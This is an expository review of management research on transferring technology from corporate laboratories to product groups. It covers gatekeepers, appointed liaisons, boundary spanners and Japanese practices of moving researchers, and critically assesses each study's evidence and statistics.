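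Katz and Tushman tried to rule out some alternative explanations. Projects with and without gatekeepers did not differ significantly in their members' age, education, or time in the laboratory or on the project. But with groups as small as five and nine, the comparison could easily have missed a fairly large difference. They did not measure technical ability, which matters more here because gatekeepers tend to be among the best technical performers. All the gatekeepers had been with their projects for almost two years or more, so managers can't have moved them onto projects that had only recently started to go well, though they may have picked promising projects for them at the start.

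The ratings may also be biased. The managers largely agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), but people who attend the same meetings can share a mistaken impression. A manager who thinks highly of a well-known engineer may also think highly of her project. However, if this bias alone explained the higher ratings, research projects with a gatekeeper should have received them too.

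The single combined score also hides what the managers were rewarding. A development project could earn a six for finishing under budget or for inventing something new. Cooperation with other parts of the organisation was the criterion closest to transfer, but there is no way to tell how much it counted.

These results all come from one American laboratory, and under Katz and Tushman's theory they should vary between companies. A firm whose products and test methods resemble those of other firms would have less need for someone to translate outside information than a firm with unusual ones, even if both call their work development.

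### Contact inside the company

In these findings, "external" means outside the corporation, so they do not show whether a gatekeeper helps a research laboratory pass its results to a product group.

The January paper comes closer. The staff had noted whether each conversation was about solving a technical problem or about administration, and Katz and Tushman counted contacts with the corporation's other divisions, such as marketing and manufacturing. They also measured how evenly the members of a project shared the conversations, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, if five pump engineers have a total of 20 conversations with the factory, the coefficient is 0 when each engineer has four and 1.5 when one has 16 and the others have one each.

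Development projects received better ratings when they had more problem-solving contact with the corporation's other divisions and when their members shared that contact more evenly. By contrast, the better-rated projects left most of the contact with outside consultants to a few people, although this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Communication impedance does not easily explain this. Katz and Tushman expected differences in language between the laboratory and the rest of the corporation, so a few good translators should have helped there too. Perhaps engineers find a factory in their own company easier to understand than an outside consultant because both work on the same products. The stage of the project may also matter. When a product is nearly ready, everyone on the team has to talk to the people who will make it, and managers are likely to think well of a project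 that has got that far.

In this laboratory, a research project would have passed results to a development project through contacts with other groups in the same department or with other departments. Projects with more problem-solving conversations of either kind did not get better ratings, whether they were research, development or technical service projects. But the managers rated each project on its own performance, so a research project that spent weeks helping a development team might have received little credit for it.

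Some of the paper's other figures look impressive partly because the sample was small. Katz and Tushman used a procedure that searches for the combination of communication measures that best accounts for the ratings. For the 13 research projects, it selected four of 14 measures, which together appeared to explain about 90 per cent of the variation between projects. With so many measures and so few projects, some combination was bound to fit well.

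Katz and Tushman concluded that programmes to increase all kinds of communication might not be the best way to improve performance. They recommended strengthening ties with the particular people and groups a project needs. Their results give a company trying to move research into products some reason to have more than one person on a development team talk to manufacturing, but they did not estimate how many more results this would move out of research.

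### Later studies of individuals

Dahlander, O'Mahony and Gann (2016) studied patents at IBM rather than relying on managers' opinions. According to ESMT Berlin's *A study shows how to find new ideas inside and outside the company*, they asked technical experts about their outside networks and counted the kinds of people each one talked to. Customers and users were the most common, followed by business partners. Some experts talked only to customers, while others talked to everyone they thought mattered in their field. The researchers then compared the breadth of these networks with the number and quality of the patents that followed.

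Experts with many kinds of outside contacts were more innovative only if they also gave those contacts a good deal of their attention. Experts who concentrated on people inside IBM did well too. The patents could not have caused the networks, because they came later. But an expert who was already a prolific inventor might have both attracted a broad network and continued to patent. Patents are also an imperfect measure of transfer, since a company can own one without using it in a product.

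Ter Wal, Criscuolo and Salter (2017), in *Making a marriage of materials*, studied what people do with outside knowledge once they have found it. They interviewed research and development staff and surveyed many scientists and engineers. They distinguished between searching for knowledge outside the firm, assimilating it so that colleagues can understand it, and promoting its use. For example, someone might read about a new coating, work out what it would mean for the company's pumps, or persuade a project team to try it.

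They argued that assimilation makes searching and promoting use more valuable, and their results supported this. People who combined assimilation with searching, whom they called gatekeepers, contributed to innovation, and so did those who combined it with promoting use, whom they called shepherds. These gatekeepers are similar to Katz and Tushman's, but they were identified by the effort they put into these activities, not by ranking their conversations. The study measured the innovation performance of individuals, so its results cannot show whether adding a gatekeeper improves a whole project.

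The shepherd is the more relevant of the two for research already inside the company, because no one has to search for it outside. When the central laboratory has invented a coating, a product group needs someone who understands what the coating means for its seals and will argue for a trial. ABC Electric's part-time liaison, whose file went unused, did neither.

According to *Impact of qualified gatekeepers on team absorptive capacity*, there is little empirical research on how individuals in a team divide up the process of taking in and using outside knowledge. In a summary of research by Ter Wal, Criscuolo and Salter, Imperial College London warns companies against employing scouts who introduce new knowledge and then move on, because that knowledge will most likely be lost.

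## Can a company appoint a gatekeeper?

The gatekeepers in the early studies had taken on the role without being asked. By the early 1990s, some companies were formally assigning technical staff to it. Nochur and Allen studied one such scheme at a major company that wanted its operating units to use more technology from its corporate research centre. The appointees had more contact with the research centre and were more likely to adopt its technologies themselves, but they were not effective in passing those technologies on to the rest of the technical staff.

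### A relay that stopped halfway

The knowledge was already inside the company and reached the appointee, but it did not pass from the appointee to colleagues.

Suppose the hypothetical pump division has 40 engineers and makes one of them its liaison to the central laboratory. Over two years the laboratory offers ten results, and he uses three of them in seals he designs himself. If a result counts as adopted once anyone in the division uses it, the transfer rate is 30 per cent. Yet the other 39 engineers design seals as they did before, and the division may lose all three results when he changes jobs.

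The abstract of Nochur and Allen's article gives the direction of these results but no figures, so the number of appointees and the size of the differences are unclear. This matters most for the negative finding, because if the company had only a dozen appointees, they could have passed on a few technologies without producing a statistically detectable effect.

The positive finding may partly reflect whom the company chose. If managers picked engineers who already admired the research centre, those engineers would probably have visited it and used its work more than their colleagues even without an appointment. Such selection would make the failure to spread technologies more surprising, since enthusiasts ought to be good advocates. A companion paper, *Technology transfer from corporate research to operations* (Nochur and Allen, 1991), dealt with how perceptions of a technology affect its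 adoption.

ABC Electric's part-time liaison had failed at the same point, but his being an outsider could help explain that. Nochur and Allen's appointees failed even though they were technical professionals who used the research themselves.

### Why colleagues may not ask

Katz and Tushman had warned of the problem a decade earlier in *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers* (1981), when a number of laboratories already had formal gatekeeper programmes. An engineer who consults a gatekeeper often has to admit that she made a mistake or doesn't understand something. Katz and Tushman, following Allen, argued that she will do this only if she feels she won't be judged for it. Making the role official may therefore discourage engineers from consulting gatekeepers.

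An engineer in the pump division whose seals keep flaking might mention it over lunch to a colleague who knows about coatings. If that colleague becomes the official liaison and sends the head of the division a monthly report, the engineer may prefer not to mention the problem until she has fixed it.

But fear of judgement can't be the whole explanation. Most of the gatekeepers in the laboratory Katz and Tushman studied were supervisors, and they presumably had some say in how the company judged the engineers who consulted them. Perhaps these supervisors had earned their colleagues' trust before they had any authority, whereas a new liaison has to earn it after getting the title.

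The lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) state that management cannot create gatekeepers. Katz and Tushman were less absolute. They thought people mostly either had an interest in outside technology or lacked it, and that managers could make this interest easier to pursue but could not order people to have it. Managers could do more to help with another part of the role, contact with colleagues.

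Nochur and Allen's result seems almost the reverse, since their appointees had plenty of contact with the source of the technology but too little influence on their colleagues. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the source of the technology matters. A manager can authorise visits to the company's own research centre, but can't order an engineer to be curious about what a university group is doing. Katz and Tushman wrote that managers could help with contact inside the group, but they meant through practical changes such as where people sit, which a new job title doesn't bring about.

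Contacts inside a group also take time to build. All 20 gatekeepers in Katz and Tushman's laboratory had worked in their project groups for at least two years. The 1981 paper doesn't give a matching figure for the rest of the staff, so it is unclear how strongly this finding supports the point. If time in the group made no difference, the probability that all 20 had been there for at least two years would be about 36 per cent if 95 per cent of the other staff had been there that long, but well under 1 per cent if only three-quarters had.

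### What promotion does to the bridge

An employee who becomes a good link between groups may not stay in the job for long. Katz and Tushman returned to the laboratory about five years after their original study to see what had become of the project supervisors. By then the company had introduced a technical ladder.

| Position after five years | Supervisors who had been gatekeepers (15) | Other supervisors (43) |
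|---|---|---|
| Higher management post | 73.3% | 37.2% |
| Higher post on the technical ladder | 6.6% | 27.9% |
| No promotion | 0% | 16.2% |
| No longer employed there | 20.0% | 18.6% |

The gatekeeper percentages represent 11 managers, one person on the technical ladder and three people who had left. The 36-percentage-point gap in promotions to management is large, but the groups are so small that its 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 56 points.

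The company does not seem to have been rewarding outside contact. In the original study, the gatekeepers who later became managers averaged 74 conversations a week with colleagues and about five with outsiders. The other supervisors who became managers averaged 71 with colleagues and one or two with outsiders. Supervisors who went up the technical ladder averaged 40 with colleagues and about as few with outsiders as the managers who had not been gatekeepers. Contact inside the laboratory distinguished the future managers much better than contact outside it. Katz and Tushman concluded that interpersonal skill decided which ladder a supervisor climbed, but supervisors who were expected to rise may also have attracted more conversation.

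Katz and Tushman did not measure whom the gatekeepers talked to after being promoted, so their study could not show whether the gatekeepers stopped relaying knowledge. However, few of Allen's gatekeepers held higher management posts, so if companies regularly promote gatekeepers, many must give up the role as they rise. A department head has less time for laboratory work, and engineers may hesitate to bring a half-formed question to someone who controls their budget.

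But promotion doesn't have to cut the link completely. Some of the best-connected people in the Irish medical devices group that Whelan and colleagues studied were senior managers, and a promoted gatekeeper can still pass news down the chain of command.

A company might promote its gatekeepers on the technical ladder to keep them close to the work, but Katz and Tushman thought that this ladder could isolate people. Companies usually give those who climb it more freedom to choose their own work, which then becomes harder to combine with anyone else's. A gatekeeper in that position might keep up every outside contact but have fewer colleagues to share the information with. The only gatekeeping supervisor on the technical ladder had first gone into management, and the company moved him after he proved ineffective as a laboratory manager.

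None of the 15 gatekeeping supervisors was still in a first-level post after five years, but 36 of the 43 other supervisors had also been promoted or had left. A new supervisor can take over the budget and the schedule within days. Replacing a gatekeeper whom the whole team is used to consulting takes much longer, if the two-year figure is a reasonable guide.

### A nominee who failed and then succeeded

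Levina and Vaast, in *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice*, compared two workplaces where managers had nominated people to link groups that did not understand each other. Both cases involved information systems and neither had a research laboratory, so they offer little evidence about how often research reaches products. But the researchers spent months on site and could watch what the nominees did all day. They had collected their data separately and at first disagreed. One thought that nominating people only created obstacles, while the other had seen a nominee play a decisive role.

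The successful nominee worked at a French insurance company that Levina and Vaast call Insura. About 400 of its 4,000 employees worked at headquarters, and the rest worked in local sales teams of about 20 agents and a manager. Headquarters staff designed posters and other sales tools that the agents considered too abstract for their clients. One marketing employee, whose colleagues had just admired her new poster, said she would be lucky if the agents didn't throw tomatoes at her. The agents made their own sales tools instead.

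The general manager chose Dominique to build an internal website that would bring the two sides together. Dominique seemed an ideal choice because he had long experience as a sales agent and team manager, and had spent the past five years in the computing department at headquarters. But he designed the site in six months without consulting the agents, because he was sure they would have no opinion about it. In the six months after its launch in December 1999, the agents used it almost only to report their sales, which they had to do to get paid.

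When Dominique saw this in the usage records, he visited about 40 of the local teams. (Judging by its staff numbers, the company had around 170.) He showed the agents how the site worked and asked what was wrong with it. They spoke freely, since many remembered him as a very successful salesman. They told him that the site didn't answer the questions from their daily work, so he added a section where they could put questions to headquarters. He and the department heads assigned six people to reply as part of their jobs, in no more than two paragraphs and within 24 hours.

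Dominique also asked former colleagues to share their sales methods on the site. Agents were reluctant at first because they competed with one another, but the home page showed photographs of those who contributed, and others began to follow. By late 2000 he had returned to headquarters and was much less involved, and both the agents and the headquarters staff were actively using the question section.

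Dominique had the same title, background and reputation throughout, so none of these can explain by itself why he failed in the spring and succeeded in the autumn. Most obviously, he went to see the people he was meant to serve. But he changed the website at the same time and persuaded headquarters to provide staff, and agents might have accepted a new system eventually anyway, so we can't tell from a single case how much each of these contributed to his success.

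His appointment did help once he began to use it, because without it the department heads might not have lent six people to a salesman with a good idea.

### When the appointee gets in the way

In the other case, a consulting firm that Levina and Vaast call Eserve was rebuilding the website of a publisher, Pubco. Each company named two people to manage the relationship, but at first none of the four connected the two companies.

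Frank, Eserve's senior representative, said his job was to speak for the client, but that he would always represent his own team's needs. He was also often busy elsewhere. Eserve's project manager, Bob, saw Pubco as a slow bureaucracy and gave little weight to its opinions. Maya, Pubco's coordinator, gave them Pubco's strategic plan and market analysis, which they dismissed as useless paper and did not pass on to the consultants doing the work. Maya began collecting complaints about Eserve and taking them to its top management. Pubco's other nominee, a vice-president, knew too little about the subject and already had a full-time job.

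These four also kept everyone else apart. They made most decisions in small meetings among themselves. Eserve's two managers blamed a firewall for keeping Pubco's staff out of the shared document system, although Eserve had solved the same problem before. Pubco's team lost confidence and drew up its own list of features the website must have. The consultants doubted that the list made strategic sense, but they recommended it anyway when Pubco threatened to withdraw funding for the next phase.

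Relations improved when two junior consultants started meeting three of Pubco's staff to work out the details. They learned each other's vocabulary and wrote a description of the new website that both sides could use. But when the consultants privately told the Pubco staff that they were worried about the features on the list, the staff followed procedure and informed Maya, who reprimanded the consultants for going outside the chain of command. A member of Pubco's team later blamed the project's early difficulties on the rule that everything had to go through its leaders.

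An appointment that fails can therefore be worse than none. If the pump division names a liaison and tells its engineers to send all their questions for the laboratory through him, it may end the lunches where they used to hear about coatings.

Levina and Vaast drew three conditions from the two cases. The person must have an accepted part, even a small one, in both groups' work. Others must regard the person as entitled to negotiate for them, and the person must see some advantage in doing the job. Dominique met all three once he had been on the road. The junior consultants met the first but lacked the standing to negotiate. Frank, whose career depended on Eserve, had little reason to take Pubco's side, much like the scientists in Tartari and colleagues' studies who favoured one world over the other.

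Levina and Vaast called the conditions necessary but not sufficient. They derived them partly from the two cases that the conditions explain, so a fair test would need new cases. The conditions can still help explain why an appointment isn't working. Nochur and Allen's appointees had presumably met the first condition, since they worked with technology from the research centre. But they may have had little to gain from the second half of the job, explaining the technology to colleagues. Engineers who adopt a better material improve their own products, but explaining it to a colleague mostly puts them behind schedule.

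### What managers can change

Katz and Tushman suggested that managers check whether each development project has a gatekeeper for the important technologies it uses. They also wanted gatekeepers to take part in the project's work and sit close to the other engineers. They based this advice on their view of how the role works and did not test the effect of moving people's desks. Levina and Vaast's cases show that distance is not always decisive. Dominique won over sales teams scattered across France. Pubco's headquarters was within half an hour's walk of Eserve's offices, but this did little good while the managers did all the talking, so putting a gatekeeper near the engineers helps only if they are free to stop by.

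Time may matter more, and a company can easily budget for the wrong part of the job. The gatekeepers who later became managers had about 15 conversations with colleagues for every one with an outsider. Many of the conversations with colleagues were no doubt ordinary supervision, and the ratio doesn't account for how long each conversation lasted. Still, if a liaison gets one day a month to visit the laboratory and no time to talk to his own colleagues afterwards, he can do only the smaller part of what those gatekeepers did. Other people may need time as well. Insura's agents got quick answers because six people at headquarters were assigned to write them.

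The appointment should last long enough for colleagues to come to trust the liaison. If few people become gatekeepers before their third year in a group, a one-year posting will often end just as colleagues are starting to ask questions. Since the company may promote a good liaison within five years, it would also make sense for a successor to work alongside him well before he leaves, so that the engineers already know whom to ask.

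Choosing the right person is harder. Levina and Vaast advised against automatically nominating the most distinguished member of a group, because stars and loyal team players may not want to be beginners in somebody else's field. Allen's gatekeepers, though, were among the best engineers in their laboratories, and Dominique's fame as a salesman was one reason the agents listened to him. But he had already left sales and had nothing to lose there by working for headquarters. A respected engineer who has begun to move towards another kind of work might suit a company better than one at the height of their career in the group.

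Managers could also appoint an engineer whom colleagues already consult and who lacks only contact with the research centre. Visits to the centre would provide that contact. Nochur and Allen's results suggest that an appointment can give an engineer such contact, but not the trust of colleagues who seek advice. The engineer would still have to explain other people's research, which a researcher who transfers with her own technology doesn't have to do. Nochur and Allen's abstract does not describe how the company chose its appointees, so their result doesn't show whether people with better connections among their colleagues would have spread more of the centre's work.

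## How have companies moved researchers into product groups?

A company can send the researcher who did the work to the product group instead of appointing a liaison. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, moving people, whether to another organisation or just to another place, is the most effective way to move knowledge, and documents are a supplement at best. Allen, whose book the slides draw on, also gave a talk titled *People and technology transfer* to European research managers in Berlin (Allen, 1990).

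Companies have moved researchers into product groups permanently, lent them temporarily, or left them in their own departments and had them work beside the people who would use the results.

### Moving for good

Suppose the inventor of the ceramic coating joins the pump division permanently and takes the coating with her. The division pays her salary, its chief engineer decides on her next raise, and the central laboratory has no further claim on her time. Once the coated seals are in production, she stays and works on another of the division's problems.

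Large Japanese electronics companies made moving from the corporate laboratory to a division a normal stage in a researcher's career. Sakakibara and Westney's *Comparative Study of the Training, Careers and Organization of Engineers* (1985) compared the computer industry in Japan and the United States, and Murakami's *Promotion of R&D Professionals in Japan* summarises their 1985 findings on electronics firms. Japanese researchers assigned to the corporate laboratory spent five to seven years doing research there, then moved to a division's own laboratory to work on development projects, and became line managers several years later. The American firms recruited in various ways and their researchers' careers followed many paths, so Sakakibara and Westney concluded that there was no typical American pattern.

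Kenney and Florida (1994), in *The organization and geography of Japanese R&D*, asked managers why researchers agreed to move. In 1991 they surveyed the 112 largest Japanese electronics and biotechnology companies, counting drug, chemical and food companies as biotechnology. They received 54 replies and interviewed managers at 23 firms. A manager at a camera and optical products company said that a researcher there develops a product, patents it, and then leads the move to a factory. If the move fails, the researcher is not well regarded, however good the prototype was. If the product makes money, the researcher may eventually run a business group.

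Evaluation at the optical company therefore depended on the transfer, so a researcher there had a personal reason to care whether the factory could make the product. At the computer company in the National Academies interviews, by contrast, the director judged his scientific projects by papers and invited talks.

The research director of a large Japanese pharmaceutical company, however, told Kenney and Florida that his firm rotated staff within research and development, "but not to production".

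### Lending a researcher

A temporary assignment keeps the researcher's place in the laboratory open. The pump company would have to decide who pays the coating's inventor before she leaves for her year in the pump division. If the laboratory keeps paying her, the division gets free help and has little reason to send her back on time. If the division pays, its managers may expect her to work on urgent problems such as leaking seals, even if they have nothing to do with the coating.

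Evaluating the transferred researcher is just as delicate. A laboratory director who counts papers will see a year with none, and the division's chief engineer, who saw her work, won't be there when the laboratory decides on promotions. Even if she has a right to return, her old project may have a new leader by then.

A researcher's return to the central laboratory can be uncertain. A manager at a leading Japanese chemical company told Kenney and Florida that he refused when the head of the central research institute asked him to transfer, but another head of research persuaded him. He had come to find some of the plant-level development work interesting, but he still wanted to go back to the central laboratory. Nothing in his account suggests that the company had promised him he could.

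Japanese companies also lend staff to other organisations, a practice called *shukko*, for training or to coordinate with the host organisation. Murakami notes that the loan doesn't end the employee's relationship with the employer. Among the researchers she surveyed, about 30 per cent in electronics companies and 46 per cent in pharmaceutical companies had been on loan. Their hosts included other companies, universities and national laboratories, so these loans are only a rough guide to what happens when a laboratory lends someone to a product group in the same firm.

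### Joint teams

Members of a joint team stay in their own departments, which continue to pay and evaluate them. Researchers therefore don't have to worry about whether they can return to the lab when the project ends, but their managers can ignore the work they did for the product group.

By the 1980s IBM's Research Division was running joint programmes with the company's development laboratories. The two sides agreed on a plan and each contributed people, so development engineers could influence the work before the research was finished, when it was still easy to change. Bell Labs' joint projects with its business units worked in much the same way.

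Kenney and Florida report that the basic research laboratories of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric worked with production facilities to develop sophisticated manufacturing equipment for the companies' own factories. Japanese semiconductor laboratories designed equipment for steps such as etching and lithography, and at first they also built it. A laboratory that supplies a factory with a machine has to deal with the people who will run it, so its researchers cannot easily end their involvement once they deliver the machine.

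### Laboratories at the factory

A company can also move a whole laboratory close to the people who use its work. Bell Labs put branch laboratories inside the plants of Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the American telephone system. One was at Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Western Electric made transistors. Bell Labs employed and evaluated the engineers in these laboratories. When they finished one design, they stayed at the plant and started on the next.

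Jack Morton, the Bell Labs vice-president who had led the development of the transistor for manufacture, explained the reasoning in *Organizing for Innovation* (1971). He counted physical closeness and belonging to the same organisation as bonds between two groups, and distance and belonging to different organisations as barriers. His rule was to put one bond and one barrier between neighbouring groups. The branch laboratory shared a site with the factory but belonged to a different organisation, Bell Labs, whose central laboratories were far away.

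The pump company would break the rule if it kept its coating researchers in another town and under another director. With both barriers in place, the coating might never reach the factory. It would also break the rule if it created two bonds by moving the researchers into the factory and putting them under the plant manager, who has pumps to ship this week and would soon have them fixing leaks instead of doing research.

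Kenney and Florida cite the same worry about Japanese firms, that research too closely tied to manufacturing turns into troubleshooting and neglects new technology that takes longer to develop. Morton, however, was describing an arrangement he helped to run, and he didn't compare it with companies organised differently. Bell Labs also had unusually secure funding, so a branch laboratory there could resist a factory's demands more easily than one that depended on the factory for its budget.

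Intel adopted the arrangement that Morton warned against, with engineers developing new manufacturing processes on the production lines. Its founders, Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce, had come from Fairchild Semiconductor, where a separate laboratory had increasing trouble getting its processes into production. Moore recalled in *Some Personal Perspectives on Research in the Semiconductor Industry* (1996) that they decided not to set up a separate research laboratory at Intel. He acknowledged that this made both development and manufacturing somewhat less efficient, because they interfered with each other, but it removed the need to transfer new processes from a laboratory to production.

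Intel could make that trade because its work was mostly development, and because it could use the large amount of semiconductor research being done at universities and other companies' laboratories. A production line may be a poor place for a company's own staff to look for new materials or new physics.

Japanese companies seem to have drawn a similar distinction between kinds of work. Kenney and Florida asked how important various factors were in choosing sites for facilities, on a scale from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Being close to a factory scored 2.14 for basic research laboratories, 3.46 for applied research and 3.96 for production engineering. The production engineering score was 4.52 among electronics firms and 3.41 in biotechnology.

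Land in the big Japanese cities was so scarce that firms often built laboratories on land they already owned, sometimes next to a working factory or where one used to be. "There is no rational choice involved," one general manager said of his company's sites. A laboratory beside a factory was therefore not always a deliberate attempt to improve the transfer of knowledge.

### How quickly conversation falls off with distance

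In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), Allen measured how the probability that two people in the same organisation talked about technical matters at least once a week changed with the distance between their desks. The probability fell steeply, and people who sat a couple of metres apart were roughly four times as likely to talk regularly as people who sat 20 metres apart. Beyond about 30 metres the probability was low, and extra distance made little difference.

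By Allen's figures, communication falls steeply only over short distances. Moving the coating laboratory from another city to a building across the car park would save a lot of travelling, but it might hardly change how often researchers and pump engineers talk in an ordinary week. Moving the researchers' desks into the engineers' corridor could change it a great deal. For the same reason, putting a branch laboratory at the far end of a large plant may do little to increase contact between its researchers and the plant's engineers.

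Companies usually seat people near those they work with, so communication would fall with distance even if distance itself had no effect. Allen found that the probability of communication also fell with distance among people in the same department, so seating by department can't be the whole explanation. But someone moved next to a stranger may have nothing to ask if they share no work.

Allen counted conversations, as he had in his work on gatekeepers. His curve, which relates how often people talk to how far apart they sit, suggests that researchers who sit with a product group will learn about its problems, but it doesn't show that the group adopts more of their results.

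### How often researchers moved in Japan

Japanese companies are popularly thought to move engineers between functions routinely, every few years. Kusunoki and Numagami (1998), in *Interfunctional transfers of engineers in Japan*, tested this belief by examining how often, when and in what patterns engineers moved at one large manufacturer that did a lot of research. Aoshima (2008), in *Mobility of R&D Workers and Technological Performance*, summarises their finding as frequent movement between departments. Kusunoki and Numagami suggested that such moves may help Japanese companies coordinate their functions. Engineers who know both sides can solve some problems themselves, without a manager calling a meeting. Because the data came from a single firm, the study could not check whether companies that moved fewer engineers coordinated any worse.

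Two later surveys suggest that researchers moved much less often than the image implies. Aoshima analysed the careers of 718 semiconductor engineers who had worked mainly in private companies. Over an average of 19 years, they had worked in an average of 2.1 of nine kinds of department, such as corporate laboratories, divisional development groups, factories and sales, which amounts to about one move each. Among those who had moved, the first move came after nine years on average, though the timing varied widely.

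Murakami surveyed researchers in eleven company laboratories and ten national laboratories in 1999. She divided their work into basic research, applied research, development and design, and other work, and counted moves between these functions. Researchers in electronics companies had moved about 1.2 times by an average age of 39, and those in pharmaceutical companies about 0.6 times by age 37. Some of these moves were only from basic to applied research, and the researcher may have stayed in the same building.

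Both surveys probably missed many permanent transfers. Murakami's questionnaires went to people working in laboratories, so they didn't reach researchers who had moved permanently to factories. Aoshima's went to members of the Japan Society of Applied Physics, and engineers who had moved into sales may well have let their membership lapse. The true figures could be closer to the popular image, at least for people who left research for good.

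Japanese engineers were more likely than Americans to move between functions. Murakami cites a 1993 comparison by Lynn, Piehler and Kieler of alumni from two leading engineering universities, Tohoku in Japan and Carnegie Mellon in the United States. About 62 per cent of the Japanese engineers had worked outside their main speciality, compared with 40 per cent of the Americans. The Japanese were also more likely to have stayed with one employer (74 per cent, against 43 per cent of the Americans). A company that expects to keep an engineer for decades has more to gain from teaching her a second function.

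Most transfers were from research to the business. The path that Sakakibara and Westney described went in that direction, and one manager in Kenney and Florida's interviews complained that his company moved people from research to sales but never from sales to research. He thought moves the other way would bring the laboratory new ideas and more knowledge of the market. In Kenney and Florida's survey, marketing was the function companies found hardest to link to research, well ahead of manufacturing.

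Moves from research into product groups seem to have become more common. Aoshima found that engineers hired in the 1980s and 1990s had moved between departments more often than those hired earlier, and that early moves to factories and business divisions had become particularly noticeable. He linked this to the slump after Japan's asset bubble collapsed, when struggling companies began to ask what their laboratories were producing and moved researchers to work closer to earning money.

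Recent recruits may appear to have moved earlier partly because of the survey date. Anyone hired in the 1990s who had moved by January 1999 must have done so within nine years, so this group would look like early movers even if nothing had changed. The higher number of moves is harder to attribute to the survey date, because the younger engineers had had less time to move.

### What managers thought worked

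Kenney and Florida asked their respondents how important various mechanisms were for linking research with manufacturing, again on a five-point scale.

| Mechanism | All firms | Electronics | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving employees from research to manufacturing | 4.02 | 4.11 | 3.92 |
| Joint meetings of managers | 3.94 | 4.07 | 3.81 |
| Teams drawn from several functions | 3.87 | 3.93 | 3.82 |
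| Annual or half-yearly conferences or technology fairs | 3.75 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| Moving employees from manufacturing to research | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.12 |
| Making manufacturing pay for research | 2.78 | 3.08 | 2.50 |

Kenney and Florida concluded that moving employees was the most important link and that earlier writers had overstated the importance of teams. But the top scores are too close to support much of a ranking. Only 53 or 54 firms rated each of the top three mechanisms. If five of them had rated employee moves one point lower, joint meetings would have come first, and if nine had, teams would also have scored higher than employee moves.

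The low score for making manufacturing pay for research is easier to understand. Some of the largest firms used internal contracts, but most respondents apparently didn't think that charging manufacturing would make its staff more interested in research.

Moving people also ranked first when Kenney and Florida asked about links between basic and applied research, scoring 4.12 overall and 4.38 among electronics firms. Such links are hard to make because the two groups can have different aims. At one pharmaceutical company, basic researchers wanted to understand the biological mechanism behind a drug, while applied scientists were satisfied once they knew that the drug worked. This is communication impedance within a single research organisation. A basic researcher who spends a year with the applied group at least learns which questions that group considers settled.

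These scores are the opinions of managers, mostly in research planning or research administration, about their own companies' practices. Nobody compared them with how many results the factories had adopted. The same managers rated adequate communication between research and manufacturing as their biggest problem in linking the two, at 4.37. That could mean moving people hadn't solved the problem, or that the problem would have been worse without the moves.

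### Did moving help a career?

Murakami compared researchers who had become managers with those who hadn't, accounting for age, doctorates, patents, papers and other factors. The table shows the change in the odds of being a manager for each additional move between functions, calculated from her results, with the 95 per cent interval.

| Laboratory | Researchers | Average moves | Change in odds per extra move | 95% interval |
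|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics companies | 308 | 1.2 | +54% | +15% to +107% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 166 | 0.6 | +4% | −37% to +73% |
| National, applied research | 311 | 0.9 | +22% | −5% to +56% |
| National, basic research | 133 | 0.5 | +2% | −44% to +87% |

In an electronics company, a researcher with a 25 per cent chance of being a manager would have about a 34 per cent chance if she had made one more move.

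Murakami had predicted that moves would help only in electronics. A printer or a copying machine has many parts that have to work together, and Japanese firms developed such products with research, manufacturing and marketing working in parallel, so a manager there needs to understand the other functions. Drug research proceeds more in sequence, from discovery through animal tests to human trials, and success in the discovery stage depends heavily on individual scientists. Murakami thought a manager in drug research needs depth in one field more than experience in several.

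The theory is sensible, but the results support it less firmly than she suggested. The relation was statistically significant only in electronics, but that doesn't show it was stronger there than in pharmaceuticals. If moves mattered equally in both industries, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed nearly one time in five.

Moves may also result from promotion, as when a company makes a researcher the head of a development group. Aoshima found that engineers who had worked in more departments thought they had risen faster than their colleagues. He pointed out that he couldn't separate moves that came with a promotion from ordinary rotation, and Murakami couldn't either.

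The electronics researchers who had been on loan to another organisation had about a third of the odds of being a manager that the others had. Murakami attributes this to missed chances to learn how their own company's functions fit together. She also cites evidence that Japanese companies sometimes use loans to get rid of unproductive employees, who are usually older. In those cases, the loan might be a sign that a career had already stalled. Researchers offered a year elsewhere, and their colleagues, can't easily tell whether the company is using the loan this way.

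These results may not apply in countries where companies choose their future managers earlier. Murakami notes that Japanese firms generally kept people who joined in the same year at the same rank and pay for their first 10 to 15 years. A researcher who moved after nine years would usually have done so before competition for management posts began. In a company that picks its future leaders after three or four years, she could return from a factory to find that people who joined when she did had been promoted above her.

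Researchers also differ in what they consider a reward. A 1991 study by the Japan Productivity Center, which Murakami cites, found that American engineers wanted to stay in front-line research and development, more strongly as they got older, while Japanese engineers increasingly wanted to become managers. The chance to run a business group might have persuaded a researcher at the optical company to move to a factory, but an American scientist might have seen it as a threat.

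### What the laboratory and the researcher give up

Engineers have less time for research while they work in a factory. Aoshima found that engineers who moved more often had fewer patents and papers, after allowing for years of service, though the relation was weak. On a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 the strongest negative one, it was −0.07 for patents and −0.13 for papers. Among engineers who had spent at least half their careers in semiconductor design and development, it was −0.04 for patents, which was not statistically significant, and −0.09 for papers.

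The timing of the first move seemed to matter more than the number of moves. Engineers who stayed longer in their first department had more patents and papers, and once Aoshima allowed for this, the penalty for moving often disappeared. He suggested that engineers who move too early don't have time to establish a speciality. This could be a particular problem in Japan, where engineers' university subjects often had little to do with the work their companies assigned them.

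Aoshima also recognised that managers might have moved weaker engineers out of the laboratory early, in which case low output would have caused the move. He cites a 1994 American study by Campion, Cheraskin and Stevens that found instead that better performers were rotated more, but he left the question open for Japan.

Patents and papers are a poor way to judge a transfer. If the coating's inventor spends a year getting the surface preparation right on the wash line, she may publish nothing, but the company will still have its new seals. Aoshima's results are therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of moving than of its benefits.

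Researchers who move into product groups also lose some contact with other specialists. Engineers who had worked in more departments talked less often with university researchers. When they had a problem to solve, they also attached less importance to universities, national laboratories and specialists in their own field outside the company. A researcher whom a pump division values for knowing the latest work on ceramics may therefore know less of it each year she stays.

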